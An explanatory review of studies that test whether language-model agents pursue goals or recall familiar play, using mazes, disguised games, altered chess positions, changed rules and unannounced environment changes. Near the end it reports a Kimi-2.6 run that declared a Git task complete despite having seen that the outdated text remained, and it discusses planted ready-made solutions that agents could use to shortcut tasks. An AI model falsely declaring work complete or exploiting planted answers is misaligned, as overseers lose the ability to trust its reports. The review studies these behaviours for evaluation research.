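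Without such examples, GPT-5 averaged 26 steps on the easy layout, 48 on the medium one and 32 on the hard one. The shortest routes were 26, 25 and 24 steps according to the table captions, though the discussion gives slightly different lengths for the last two. The extra steps are weak evidence against goal pursuit, because an agent that can't see the map has to explore, and even an ideal explorer would sometimes take a wrong turn. A conventional route-planner working from the same partial map would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers deliberately left one out.

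A tester who tried GPT-5-mini on only one layout could have reached opposite conclusions about it, depending on which layout they chose. With or without examples, it always reached the goal on the easy and hard layouts and never did on the medium one. The medium layout is an S-shaped channel with shallow bays that look like shortcuts, while on the hard layout, heading straight up leads to the goal by a slightly longer route. An agent that tends to move towards the goal's position could therefore succeed on the hard layout and get trapped in the medium one. But this can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5-mini also got round the barrier on the easy layout.

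Many of the weaker models tended to go up or right whatever the layout, and got stuck in corners for dozens of steps. When asked to explore the easy map, Llama-3.3-70B uncovered 34.85% of it, compared with 53.71% for random moves. A comparison of mirrored grids can hide a preference for going up or right if the tester averages over random goal positions.

### Later models and harder mazes

*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, July 2026) reports results for mazes that the agent never sees. The agent knows the size of the grid and its starting position, and after each move it receives a sentence about what happened. It has to find a key, open a treasure chest and leave through the only exit. Some mazes have pits, which transport the agent to another pit, or rivers, which carry it downstream in a direction it isn't told.

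The pits change the agent's position during play. On two sets of 3×3 mazes without pits or rivers, GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 65% and 49% of attempts, and on a set with pits in 36%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Light went from 79% and 71% to 42%. An agent moving at random succeeded in 24.3% and 16.7% of attempts without pits and 24.8% with them, so the mazes with pits were no harder to solve by luck. The two models lost part of their advantage over chance, probably because they lost track of where they were. However, the sets contained different mazes, so this is not a paired comparison like the one with the mirrored grids.

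Potapov also tested stronger models in a few runs on 5×4 mazes with both pits and rivers. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about 40%, compared with 3.2% for random moves. When the agents could write notes to themselves before each move, their success rates rose to 60% and 70%. Because the task was otherwise the same, this improvement suggests that many of the earlier failures came from poor tracking of the maze rather than failure to pursue the exit. With so few runs, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

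### Relocation and other changes during play

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, changed the game while it was in progress. Their agent had to collect three key fragments and open a door. It saw only a 5×5 window, which sometimes contained errors, but it could spend energy to look further or to reveal uncertain squares. Hazards could spread to neighbouring squares at every step. Every 25 steps, the reliability of actions and the energy they used could change, and every 50 steps the agent could be moved to a landmark elsewhere on the grid. At step 100, the agent's moves began to fail more often or its sensing began to use more energy.

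Each model played 50 random games at each grid size with all these changes switched on. The table shows each model's success rate, followed by its average number of steps in the games it won.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35) | 40% (51) | 26% (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23) | 22% (32) | 30% (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43) | 28% (37) | 38% (73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31) | 42% (55) | 32% (53) |
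| Qwen3-235B | 2% (110) | 0% | 0% |

With 50 games, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so most of the differences between the first four models could be due to chance. Larger grids were generally harder, although GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro did better on 10×10 than on 8×8.

The wins are also limited evidence of adaptation. On the 6×6 grids, the four stronger models averaged between 23 and 43 steps per win, while the first relocation came after 50 steps and the drift after 100. Many winning agents therefore probably never faced either change. Agents that ran out of time did face both, but they may have failed for other reasons.

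To separate the causes, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested one change at a time and varied its strength. The results were erratic. For example, GPT-5.2 won almost every game when it was relocated every ten steps, but did worse at some longer intervals. The researchers suggest that frequent relocation gives an agent free exploration, which is plausible, since being moved can bring it closer to a key. But each result comes from only five games, and even five wins out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about 50%, so these results can't establish how any model responds to relocation.

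### Do the agents infer unstated objectives?

The two researchers also suggest that some models partly inferred objectives they were not given. They never told the agents to minimise steps or maximise the score, yet some models seemed to do so. Their main example is GPT-5 mini, which had the shortest wins at every grid size and the best average scores on the smallest and largest grids.

The objectives were partly stated, however. The prompt told the agents that actions had costs and that their job was "NOT just to finish", and the agents saw their score and step count every turn. A model that kept its costs down may simply have been responding to these hints.

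The averages are also misleading because they include only games that the model won. Suppose one agent wins ten easy games in 20 steps each and ten hard games in 60 steps each, while another wins only the easy games, also in 20 steps each. The first agent averages 40 steps and the second averages 20, even though they are equally efficient on the easy games and the first wins more often. This may partly explain GPT-5 mini's low averages on the two smaller grids, where it won fewer games than the other three strong models. The explanation is less obvious for the 10×10 grids, where GPT-5 mini won slightly more often than GPT-5.2 and took half as many steps. Comparing only the games that both models won would show whether GPT-5 mini still took fewer steps.

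Even a real gap could arise without a second objective. An agent whose only goal is to open the door has good reason to take a direct route and avoid hazards, which also saves steps and protects its score. To show that an agent also pursues points, a tester could change how many points a hazard deducts while keeping its effect on the agent's chances of reaching the door the same. This change should sometimes alter the route of an agent that also pursues points, but not the route of one that pursues only the door.

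## Can changed rules separate recall from play towards a goal?

A random maze is new to a language model, so finding a way through it is some evidence against recall. Good play in a well-known game is harder to interpret. The text used in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, includes records of chess games, opening guides and advice on tic-tac-toe. A model that imitates those records by playing the move that most often came next will usually play well without working out what wins, because the players it copies planned their moves to win.

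A tester can change a known game in four ways. The tester can rename its parts, or build an isomorphic variant, which looks different but has the same structure, so the same strategy wins. The tester can also keep the rules and set up an unfamiliar position. The fourth way is to change a rule or the winning condition, which creates a counterfactual rule variant where the familiar strategy may no longer win.

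### One tic-tac-toe position under each change

Suppose X holds the centre and the bottom-right corner, O holds the two top corners, and it is X's turn. Unless X takes the top-middle square, O will win on its next turn by completing the top row.

If the tester calls the marks B and W and leaves out the name of the game, the best move is still the top-middle square. A model that chose that square before but now chooses another was relying on the usual words and symbols.

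For an isomorphic variant, the tester can replace the grid with the numbers 1 to 9. The players take turns to claim a number, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe again, as one can see by arranging the numbers in a magic square:

$$\begin{array}{ccc}2&7&6\\9&5&1\\4&3&8\end{array}$$

Every row, column and diagonal of the magic square sums to 15, and no other set of three numbers in it does, so reaching 15 is the same as completing a line. In the example, X holds 5 and 8 and O holds 2 and 6. X has to take 7, because O would otherwise take it and win. A model that has only memorised moves on a grid can't use them here unless it recognises the magic square and translates the numbers back into positions on the grid.

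Tic-tac-toe is a poor game for testing a model on unfamiliar positions. Each of the nine squares can be X, O or empty, which gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and most of those can't occur in a real game. A model could have seen all the ones that can occur during training.

The last change, which makes completing a line lose the game, has the largest effect. Taking the top-middle square saved X in the ordinary game, but now O can force a win by replying in the bottom-left corner. X must then fill two of the three remaining squares, and any two of them will complete either the middle row or the middle column.

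X should take the bottom-left corner instead. A player who starts in the centre can't lose this version if they always answer with the square opposite the opponent's last move. That player never holds two opposite squares, so they can't complete a line through the centre, and they can't complete an edge before the opponent has completed the opposite edge. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, following this policy here would be a blunder, because O would complete the top row.

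Unlike an isomorphic variant, an inverted winning condition can expose a model that recognises tic-tac-toe and plays it from memory. But a model may also have read about the copying strategy. A tester could reduce that risk with a less common rule, such as one where rows and columns lose while diagonals win.

### Tic-tac-toe and Nim in disguise

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe and Nim. They studied how well language models play and whether a memory of earlier games helps. They did not design the experiment to detect goals, but it is useful here because they scored individual moves in several isomorphic variants.

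Rada and Lisý sorted nine models into three tiers (efficient, intermediate and frontier) by their public benchmark results. Each model played 100 games of every version against a program that plays perfectly, and went first in half of them. A move counted as optimal if that program could have played it. They left out positions in which every legal move was equally good.

The first disguise changed only the marks and the name, and the second was the game of reaching 15. The third added 5 to every number, which raised the winning total to 30. The fourth was a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps. The researchers also counted how often summaries of the models' reasoning named tic-tac-toe. The table shows the share of optimal moves, followed by the share of summaries that named the game in the two hardest disguises.

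| Model | Tier | Ordinary | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story | Named: sum to 30 | Named: river story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Efficient | 88.0% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 42% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Efficient | 95.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% | 26% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Efficient | 90.1% | 90.1% | 77.9% | 83.5% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | Intermediate | 92.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 58% | 86% |
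| Gemini 3 Flash | Intermediate | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 41% | 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Intermediate | 94.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% | 63% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | Frontier | 98.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 44% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Frontier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| GLM-5.2 | Frontier | 95.7% | 100% | 93.7% | 95.9% | 28% | 76% |

No model did worse at reaching 15 than on the ordinary grid. Rada and Lisý suggest this is because the magic square is a well-known puzzle. The version with a total of 30 is less likely to appear in training data, and six of the nine models still did at least as well on it as on the grid. This counts against the simplest form of recall, in which a model has stored a reply to each arrangement of Xs and Os. Such a model would have no stored reply when its opponent holds 7 and 11 and needs 12. Guessing would not explain the scores either, since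 only one of the five moves available in that position is optimal.

The results are weaker evidence against the possibility that a model recognises the game and then recalls how to play it. When only the marks and the name had changed, the share of summaries that named tic-tac-toe ranged from 36% for GPT-5 mini to 100% for Qwen 3.5. These figures are minimum rates of recognition, because a model can recognise a game without mentioning it. Rada and Lisý accept that their disguises don't cleanly separate reasoning from recall.

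Their best evidence that a model can play well without recognizing the game comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When the total was 30, it named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of summaries, yet 99.1% of its moves were optimal. In the river story, it named the game in 19% of summaries, and only 70.3% of its moves were optimal. The small difference in recognition is unlikely to explain most of that drop. The model may have had trouble turning the story into a game position, which would be a capability problem.

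In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles. Rada and Lisý used piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the player who took the last stone lost. They disguised the game as dimming light bulbs, adding stones up to a target, and helping characters escape across a grid. Adding stones was the hardest disguise for most of the weaker models, but the frontier models still made at least 99% of their moves optimally. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 98.0% to 91.7%. Even in that disguise, every model named Nim in at least 71% of summaries, so the models could easily have succeeded by remembering Nim's well-documented strategy.

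### Chess positions that nobody plays

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) kept the rules of chess the same and varied how familiar the positions were. They were also studying memorisation rather than goals. They couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they used a database of games between strong players as a guide to what the models had probably seen.

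They prepared three sets of 500 positions. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in the database. To make less familiar ones, they played ten random legal moves per side from the normal start and discarded any position that was in the database. For the least familiar set, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares and kept only positions that passed a few validity checks. Each model received a position in standard text notation and had to recommend one move.

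The chess engine Stockfish then measured how much the move weakened the player's position, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A loss below 10 means the move was about as good as the engine's own choice. The maximum loss was 1,000, which Pleiss and colleagues also assigned to illegal moves. The table gives the share of legal moves and the average loss for three of the settings they tested, using the answers the models gave as start and target squares.

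| Model | Familiar | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% legal, loss 175 | 72.0%, loss 514 | 32.4%, loss 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% legal, loss 56 | 79.0%, loss 441 | 35.0%, loss 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% legal, loss 9 | 100%, loss 70 | 87.6%, loss 287 |

Models from other companies showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions and 51.6% of positions with randomly placed pieces. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.2% and 72.0%, but the second drops to 54.3% without the answers that hit a length limit.

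With random placement, even the legal moves of the GPT models at their lowest setting were no better than legal moves chosen at random. The good opening moves of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are therefore weak evidence that it works out what wins, since it seems unable to do so when it has nothing to recall about the position.

### Do the two results conflict?

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. A model can translate a position in a disguised game of tic-tac-toe into one it knows, but no translation would turn randomly placed chess pieces into a known opening. A model that recognises games and then recalls how to play them could therefore produce most of the results in both sets.

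The games also differ greatly in difficulty. The frontier models that Rada and Lisý tested were nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, but each lost all ten games of ordinary, undisguised Connect Four against a search program that sometimes makes mistakes. So a model can play a well-known game badly because the game is hard, and a poor result in an unfamiliar chess position may have the same cause.

When a model plays worse after the pieces are placed at random, the cause may partly be that good moves are harder to find, not only that it can no longer rely on recall. Pleiss and colleagues ran their test positions through Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Its average loss was about 4 centipawns in familiar positions and 54 in randomly placed ones, so random placement made good moves harder to find even for a strong chess engine. But Leela's self-play games don't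 look like random placements either, so unfamiliarity may explain some of its loss too.

Pleiss and colleagues place more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. Someone who knows the rules of chess should take longer over a strange board but still make a legal move. But random placement left the player in check in 54% of positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check may only make moves that end the check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the randomly placed positions with a check. Its overall error rate implies a rate of only about 0.9% in those without a check. So most of GPT-5's apparent failure to follow the rules in strange positions was a failure to deal with check. Weaker models also had trouble when not in check. In positions without a check, GPT-4o made illegal moves 32.7% of the time after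 random moves and 51.7% of the time with random placement.

The studies also differ in reasoning effort. Rada and Lisý generally set it to high, while most of the chess results come from the lowest available settings. The gap between the two GPT-5 rows in the table suggests that reasoning effort has a large effect on results.

The chess results are therefore fairly good evidence that models that do little reasoning rely on familiar positions, both to find good moves and to follow the rules. They are very weak evidence about whether the models are trying to win, because an agent that wants to win but overlooks a check will also propose an illegal move.

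### What happens when the rules change

Changing a familiar task's assumptions to detect memorisation is usually associated with Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They altered the conditions of 11 tasks that language models did well on, for instance by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. A model that relies on memorised answers should do worse under the new conditions, whereas one with a general method should do about equally well under both if they are equally difficult.

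In Wu and colleagues' chess task, the model had to say whether a sequence of four opening moves was legal. They then swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops. The accuracy of GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, fell from 87.8% to 53.6%. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would have scored 50%, and the 3.6-point difference could easily be chance. However, the pieces still moved in the usual way, so this tests an unfamiliar starting position rather than a changed rule. The model also only had to judge moves it was given, not play towards a win.

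Their version of the card game SET comes closer to changing the winning condition. Each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every attribute, their values are all the same or all different. The model saw a board of 12 cards and two members of a set, and had to find the third. Under the changed rule, exactly two of the three cards had to share a number, while the other attributes worked as before.

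When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 found the right card every time under the ordinary rule of SET and 61% of the time under the new one. Without that instruction, its accuracy fell from 100% to 21%. The new rule doesn't look much harder. Given two cards, only one card normally completes the set, whereas under the new rule either of two cards would. The drop is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4 was partly relying on its experience of ordinary SET, but the evidence concerns a model from 2023.

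Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested whether newer models could apply rules they were given. They gave each model the complete rules of 35 games in a formal logical language and asked it to list the legal moves or work out the next position. The models did not have to play well, so the results show how well they understood the rules, not whether they tried to win.

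Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models, gave exactly the right next position 95.6% of the time and exactly the right position after five moves from the start 73.4% of the time. Świechowski and colleagues then renamed everything in the rules except the language's own keywords. Gemini's success rate fell to 64.3% with random strings as names and to 52.3% with ordinary but irrelevant words such as "chair" and "forest", perhaps because the words' usual meanings interfered. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 38.9% to 7.9% with random strings and 1.4% with ordinary words, which doesn't fit the researchers' description of the overall decline as mild.

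GPT-OSS 120B's performance fell far less when Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe. One likely reason is that tracking a whole game state exactly is harder than choosing one good move. One wrong fact makes a state-tracking answer count as a failure, but a model that gets part of a tic-tac-toe position wrong can still choose the right square.

Nim is one of the few games in recent tests with an inverted winning condition. In the usual mathematical version, the player who takes the last stone wins, but in Rada and Lisý's version that player loses. The best strategy is the same for both until a move would leave only piles of one stone. With piles of 1 and 3 stones, for example, a player should take two stones from the larger pile if taking the last stone wins, leaving 1 and 1, but take the whole larger pile if taking the last stone loses, leaving the opponent a single stone. A model that recalled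 the wrong version would make the right moves for most of the game but lose at the end.

This makes Rada and Lisý's overall score an imprecise measure of adaptation to the inverted winning condition, and they didn't test the game under the other one. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) uses MetaNIM Arena, a simulator that includes both versions of Nim-type games. A tester could give the same model the same piles under each winning condition and score only the positions where the best moves differ.

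### A weak grasp of the rule or no goal?

Suppose an agent playing inverted tic-tac-toe takes the top-middle square in the example and loses. It may have blocked out of habit, which would suggest recall. It may instead have misunderstood the new rule and believed it was preventing a loss, or understood the rule but failed to see three moves ahead. In either of these last two cases, it could still have been trying to win.

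Wu and colleagues checked whether the model understood each altered task by also asking it a much simpler question, which it would answer correctly only if it used the new conditions. In the chess task, they asked where the knights and bishops started. GPT-4 answered correctly every time, so its poor performance didn't come from overlooking the swap. In SET, they asked whether three given cards formed a set, and GPT-4 was right 96% of the time under the new rule when it reasoned step by step. Simply misreading the rule is therefore unlikely to explain its errors in finding a card.

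The control question has to test the rule that was changed. Asking for the legal moves is sensible if the tester has changed how a piece moves, but it is useless in inverted tic-tac-toe, where any empty square is legal under both rules. There, the tester should show the agent finished boards and ask who won. The tester could also offer positions in which one move completes a line and another doesn't. An agent that identifies the winners correctly but keeps completing lines probably has a habit that overrides the rule. If the agent avoids these immediate losses and fails only when it has to look further ahead, it more likely lacks the ability to plan.

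An agent that can repeat a rule may still fail to apply it. Świechowski and colleagues used several games, including one about farmers who trade goods. It lacked two rules that common sense would suggest, so a player who bought or grew something lost any different goods they already held. When asked whether the description contained mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission. But when it had to work out the next position from the rules as written, it behaved as though the missing rules were there. Testers should therefore ask the agent about positions from the games it plays, as well as about the rule in general.

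An agent that fails such a control may still be able to learn the rule. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy at two-digit addition in base 9 rose from 38.6% with no worked examples to 88.4% with sixteen. The examples made GPT-4 better at doing what the prompt had already asked for, which is no reason to say they gave it the goal of adding correctly.

These controls can make failure in the invented inverted game stronger evidence for the rival explanation. With only an even chance that the agent could play the game, failure favoured that explanation by 1.5 to 1. If the control questions raise that chance to 90%, an agent pursuing the goal would pass with probability 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 and fail with probability 0.28. Under the rival explanation, the probability of failure is still 0.90, so failure would favour it by about 3.2 to 1.

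## Does it matter whether the agent is told of the change?

When Wu and colleagues changed the rules of SET, they stated the new rule in the prompt, and GPT-4 only had to apply it. An agent has to do more when the change is unannounced. Suppose it must leave a grid through a red door, and the tester has changed the lock so that the red key no longer fits. The agent must first encounter evidence of the change, for instance by trying the key and finding that the door stays shut. It then has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, revise its plan and carry it out. If the tester states in the prompt that the red key no longer opens the red door, the agent only has to revise its plan and carry it out.

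The game-trained agents in the Atari and CoinRun tests could not have used an announcement of the change, so every perturbation they faced was unannounced. Researchers can test a language-model agent on the same change with and without an announcement, and the difference in results shows how much of a failure comes from lacking that information. This matters for detecting goal pursuit because an agent that still has the goal of getting out will keep going back to the red door if it is acting on the information that the red key works.

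### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with agents that type commands into a computer terminal to do tasks such as counting error messages in log files and starting a server. The paper studies adaptation rather than goal detection, but its experiments keep the goal fixed while changing the agent's surroundings, as a perturbation test does.

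They describe a task by its instruction $I$, its environment $E$ and a grader $G$, a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. A successful run usually relies on something that the instruction doesn't guarantee, such as the logs being in the usual text encoding. The researchers alter the environment to $E'$, in which one such assumption is false, and compare three versions of the task:

$$T_{\text{base}}=(I,E,G),\qquad T_{\text{novel}}=(I,E',G),\qquad T_{\text{disc}}=(I_{\text{disc}},E',G)$$

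The instruction $I_{\text{disc}}$ in the disclosed version states what has changed but gives no advice on how to deal with it. If $P$ is the share of runs that succeed, the measures are

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}}=P_{\text{base}}-P_{\text{novel}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}}=P_{\text{disc}}-P_{\text{novel}},\qquad \rho_{\text{rec}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}$$

The adaptation gap $\Delta_{\text{adapt}}$ is the performance the agent loses when the change is unannounced. The disclosure gain $\Delta_{\text{disc}}$ is the performance it regains when the prompt describes the change, and the recovery fraction $\rho_{\text{rec}}$ is the disclosure gain divided by the adaptation gap.

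A system called AGNI, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, generates the altered tasks. It attempts each original task eight times, looks for assumptions that the successful runs relied on, and proposes changes that would break those assumptions. It keeps an altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts. The last requirement favours GPT-5.5 in comparisons with other models, since it has already solved every altered task at least once.

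The table shows the results on ET-eval, a set of 140 pairs of original and altered tasks, with five runs per model on each task. The last column gives the share of altered-task runs in which the agent repeated a failed approach or changed it only superficially.

| Model | Original | Altered, unannounced | Adaptation gap (points) | Runs with a repeated failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 9.8% |
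| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 28.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but twelve points lower on the altered ones. So success on the original task is a poor predictor of how well an agent will handle a change, as it was for the agents that played Pong.

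### What disclosure recovers

Describing the change in the prompt helped every model, recovering 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1%. For GPT-5.5, that range implies a success rate of about 88% to 93% when it was told of the change, compared with 74.5% when it had to discover the change itself.

Most of the loss therefore came from the agents not knowing what had changed. An agent that had stopped pursuing the task would gain little from being told about a text encoding. The remaining loss, about a fifth to two-fifths of each model's gap, is closer to an ordinary capability problem, because the altered tasks often take extra work even when the agent knows about the obstacle.

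One weakness of comparing announced with unannounced changes is that an announcement also warns the agent that something about the task is odd. That warning alone might make the agent check its work more carefully. A tester could measure the warning's effect by announcing a true but irrelevant change.

### Where the runs went wrong

Telling the agent about the change removes the need both to notice it and to diagnose it, so disclosure can't show which of the two is harder. To separate them, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs and mark how far each one got. As agents, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 55.3%. They successfully changed strategy in 77.5% and 47.1% of runs.

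Grok's main difficulty was thus working out what a surprising result meant. The set-up could have widened the difference between Grok and GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 judged both models' runs and ran with high reasoning effort, while Grok ran in a mode without reasoning. The judge counted only what an agent's visible reasoning and commands supported, which may penalise a model that writes little. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without extended reasoning and had the smallest gap, so running without it doesn't necessarily lead to a large gap.

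In one task, a tampered copy of `nohup`, a command for keeping programs running in the background, would not start a server. One GPT-5.4-mini run read the launch log, dropped the command and finished the task, while another kept issuing launch commands that used it. We can infer little about the agent's goal from the second run, because the agent was still trying to start the server, apparently without realising what was stopping it.

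In a more informative failure, the agent had to restore a missing update to a biography using Git, a program that tracks versions of files. When two versions conflict, Git normally stops so the user can choose which text to keep. In the altered environment, Git reused an old decision, kept the outdated biography and marked the conflict as resolved. In two runs, Kimi-2.6 read the biography and recognised that the old text was still there. It fetched the missing update in one run, but in the other it accepted Git's "resolved" status and declared the task complete.

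This resembles the moved coin in CoinRun. A resolved conflict and a restored text normally go together, but the change separated them, so in the second run the model behaved like an agent aiming for the status message. It had already seen the evidence that the text was wrong, which makes ignorance a less convincing explanation than in the server task. But this is a single run, and the successful run shows that the model doesn't always stop at the message.

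An agent could also succeed on these tasks by imitating the usual steps of debugging. The researchers wanted realistic changes, and a GPT-5.5 judge rated 72% of them as recognisable or documented problems in real software. Training data contains many accounts of people fixing such problems. Singh and colleagues also raised small models' success by training them on altered tasks, so models can learn at least part of the skill through practice.

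### What a game version would need

A game version of this test would keep the prompt and the winning condition but change something the agent relied on in its successful games. In the locked-door grid, the tester would first record that the agent usually uses the red key on the red door. The new version should make that plan fail but leave another way out, which a search program could confirm. If the agent is told of the change, the prompt would say that the key no longer fits but not where else to go.

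The agent must also be able to discover the change in time to respond. With a lock, it can do this by trying the key, which takes a move or two. In a single game of inverted tic-tac-toe, an agent that hasn't been told that completing a line now loses can't discover this until someone completes a line and the game ends. An agent that wants to win will play the ordinary strategy and lose, just like an agent that only recalls that strategy. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the result doesn't help the tester distinguish the two. The tester therefore has to announce a changed winning condition, unless the agent plays several games and remembers them.

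AGNI avoids this problem because it keeps the same goal in all three versions. This also limits its use as a test of goals, since the results can show that an agent finds new ways to reach a fixed goal, but not that it would choose differently if the goal changed.

### Rules that drift without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task closer to a game with a hidden rule. In each episode, the agent has a role in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing and receives 12 batches of eight cases. Each case consists of eight numbers, and the agent must choose one of four actions, from the mildest intervention to the strongest. The hidden rule determines the reward for each action. The agent knows the four general forms the rule can take, such as a weighted sum or a list of conditions that must all hold. It doesn't know which form applies or which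 of the numbers matter.

Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 test cases and see the payoff each of the four actions would give. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. It stops using one number and starts using another. It also reverses the effect of a third, so that a high value now calls for a milder action instead of a stronger one. The agent can detect the change from falling payoffs or by running its test cases again.

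The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for actions that pay nearly as well as the best one. If $\bar p$ is the agent's average credit and $\bar b$ the average for random choice, then

$$\mathrm{CA}=\frac{\bar p-\bar b}{1-\bar b}$$

This has the same form as Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, but it compares the agent with a perfect player rather than with the best the model is capable of. A low score may therefore reflect limited ability.

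Of the eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9%. For the six models that did clearly better than chance, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. All six then improved, but in the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below the level they had reached before it.

Three further settings help to explain the difficulty:

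| Setting | Average change in calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|
| The rule never changes | +6.2 points |
| Completed cases stay visible to the agent | +9.4 points |
| The agent must run test cases before every batch | −2.0 points |

Normally the harness deletes completed cases from the agent's input and leaves only the payoffs. Keeping the completed cases visible gives the agent evidence it would otherwise have to gather itself, and this helped more than removing the change. Forcing agents to test more cases didn't help, so reluctance to explore is unlikely to be the main problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents choose uninformative cases, though they didn't measure this directly.

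GPT-6 Sol scored almost the same whether or not the rule changed. The researchers say this is because it was already near its ceiling. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the lasting drop they report for all the stronger models after the change. Such a drop should leave room for a higher score when the rule stays the same.

The agent is not told of the change in any of these settings. Two kinds of announcement would be worth adding. Telling the agent only that the rule has changed would remove the need to notice the change, but the agent would still have to work out the new rule. Describing the new rule in full would remove both needs and show whether the agent can apply the rule. Running the test without a change is no substitute for either announcement, because the agent then has no new rule to learn.

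The researchers asked the agents what they believed the rule was, just before the change and again at the end, and kept these answers out of the agents' later input. In 36.3% of comparable episodes, the agent gave the same description both times. For GPT-6 Luna the figure was 65.6%. An agent whose description stays the same may be choosing the action it expects to have the highest payoff, but be wrong about which action that is. Its falling score is evidence that its belief is outdated, and almost no evidence about whether it is pursuing the payoff.

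### Solutions that agents see and ignore

A change can also make a task easier without the agent being told. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions where agents were likely to find them. For Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, they placed a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, in which agents manage emails, notes and payments through simulated apps, they added a command to the help page, with a note that the command "returns the complete solution to this task".

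On Terminal-Bench, the three main models saw the file in 79% to 81% of runs and opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in 37% to 50% of all runs. GPT-OSS-120B did so in about 46% of the runs in which it had seen the file. On AppWorld, every model saw the command in more than 90% of runs and used it in fewer than 7%. GPT-OSS-120B saw it in 97.5% of runs, used it in 0.5%, and completed only 43.1% of the tasks.

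Leaving the solutions unused may suggest weak goal pursuit, since an agent that chooses actions because they bring about an outcome should take an easy route to it. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, a failure to use available resources also counts against a model. The agents were able to use the solutions. When the prompt told GPT-OSS-120B to look for the file and run it, it did so in 95% of Terminal-Bench runs, and its success rate rose from 55.9% to 81.7%. But that prompt was an order, so obedience is enough to explain the 95%. A fairer comparison with AGNI's disclosed condition would only tell the agent that the file contains a working solution.

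The agents may also have left the solution alone out of restraint. A person asked to do a piece of work may regard using a ready-made answer as cheating, and a model may have learned the same attitude. To check for this, Engländer and colleagues used another model, GLM-4.7, to review what two of the agents wrote in the three turns after each time they saw the solution. The review found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as a trap. GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it preferred its own approach in 4.9% of the Terminal-Bench runs in which it saw the file and left it alone, and such statements were even rarer elsewhere. In most cases, the agents either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it only in passing.

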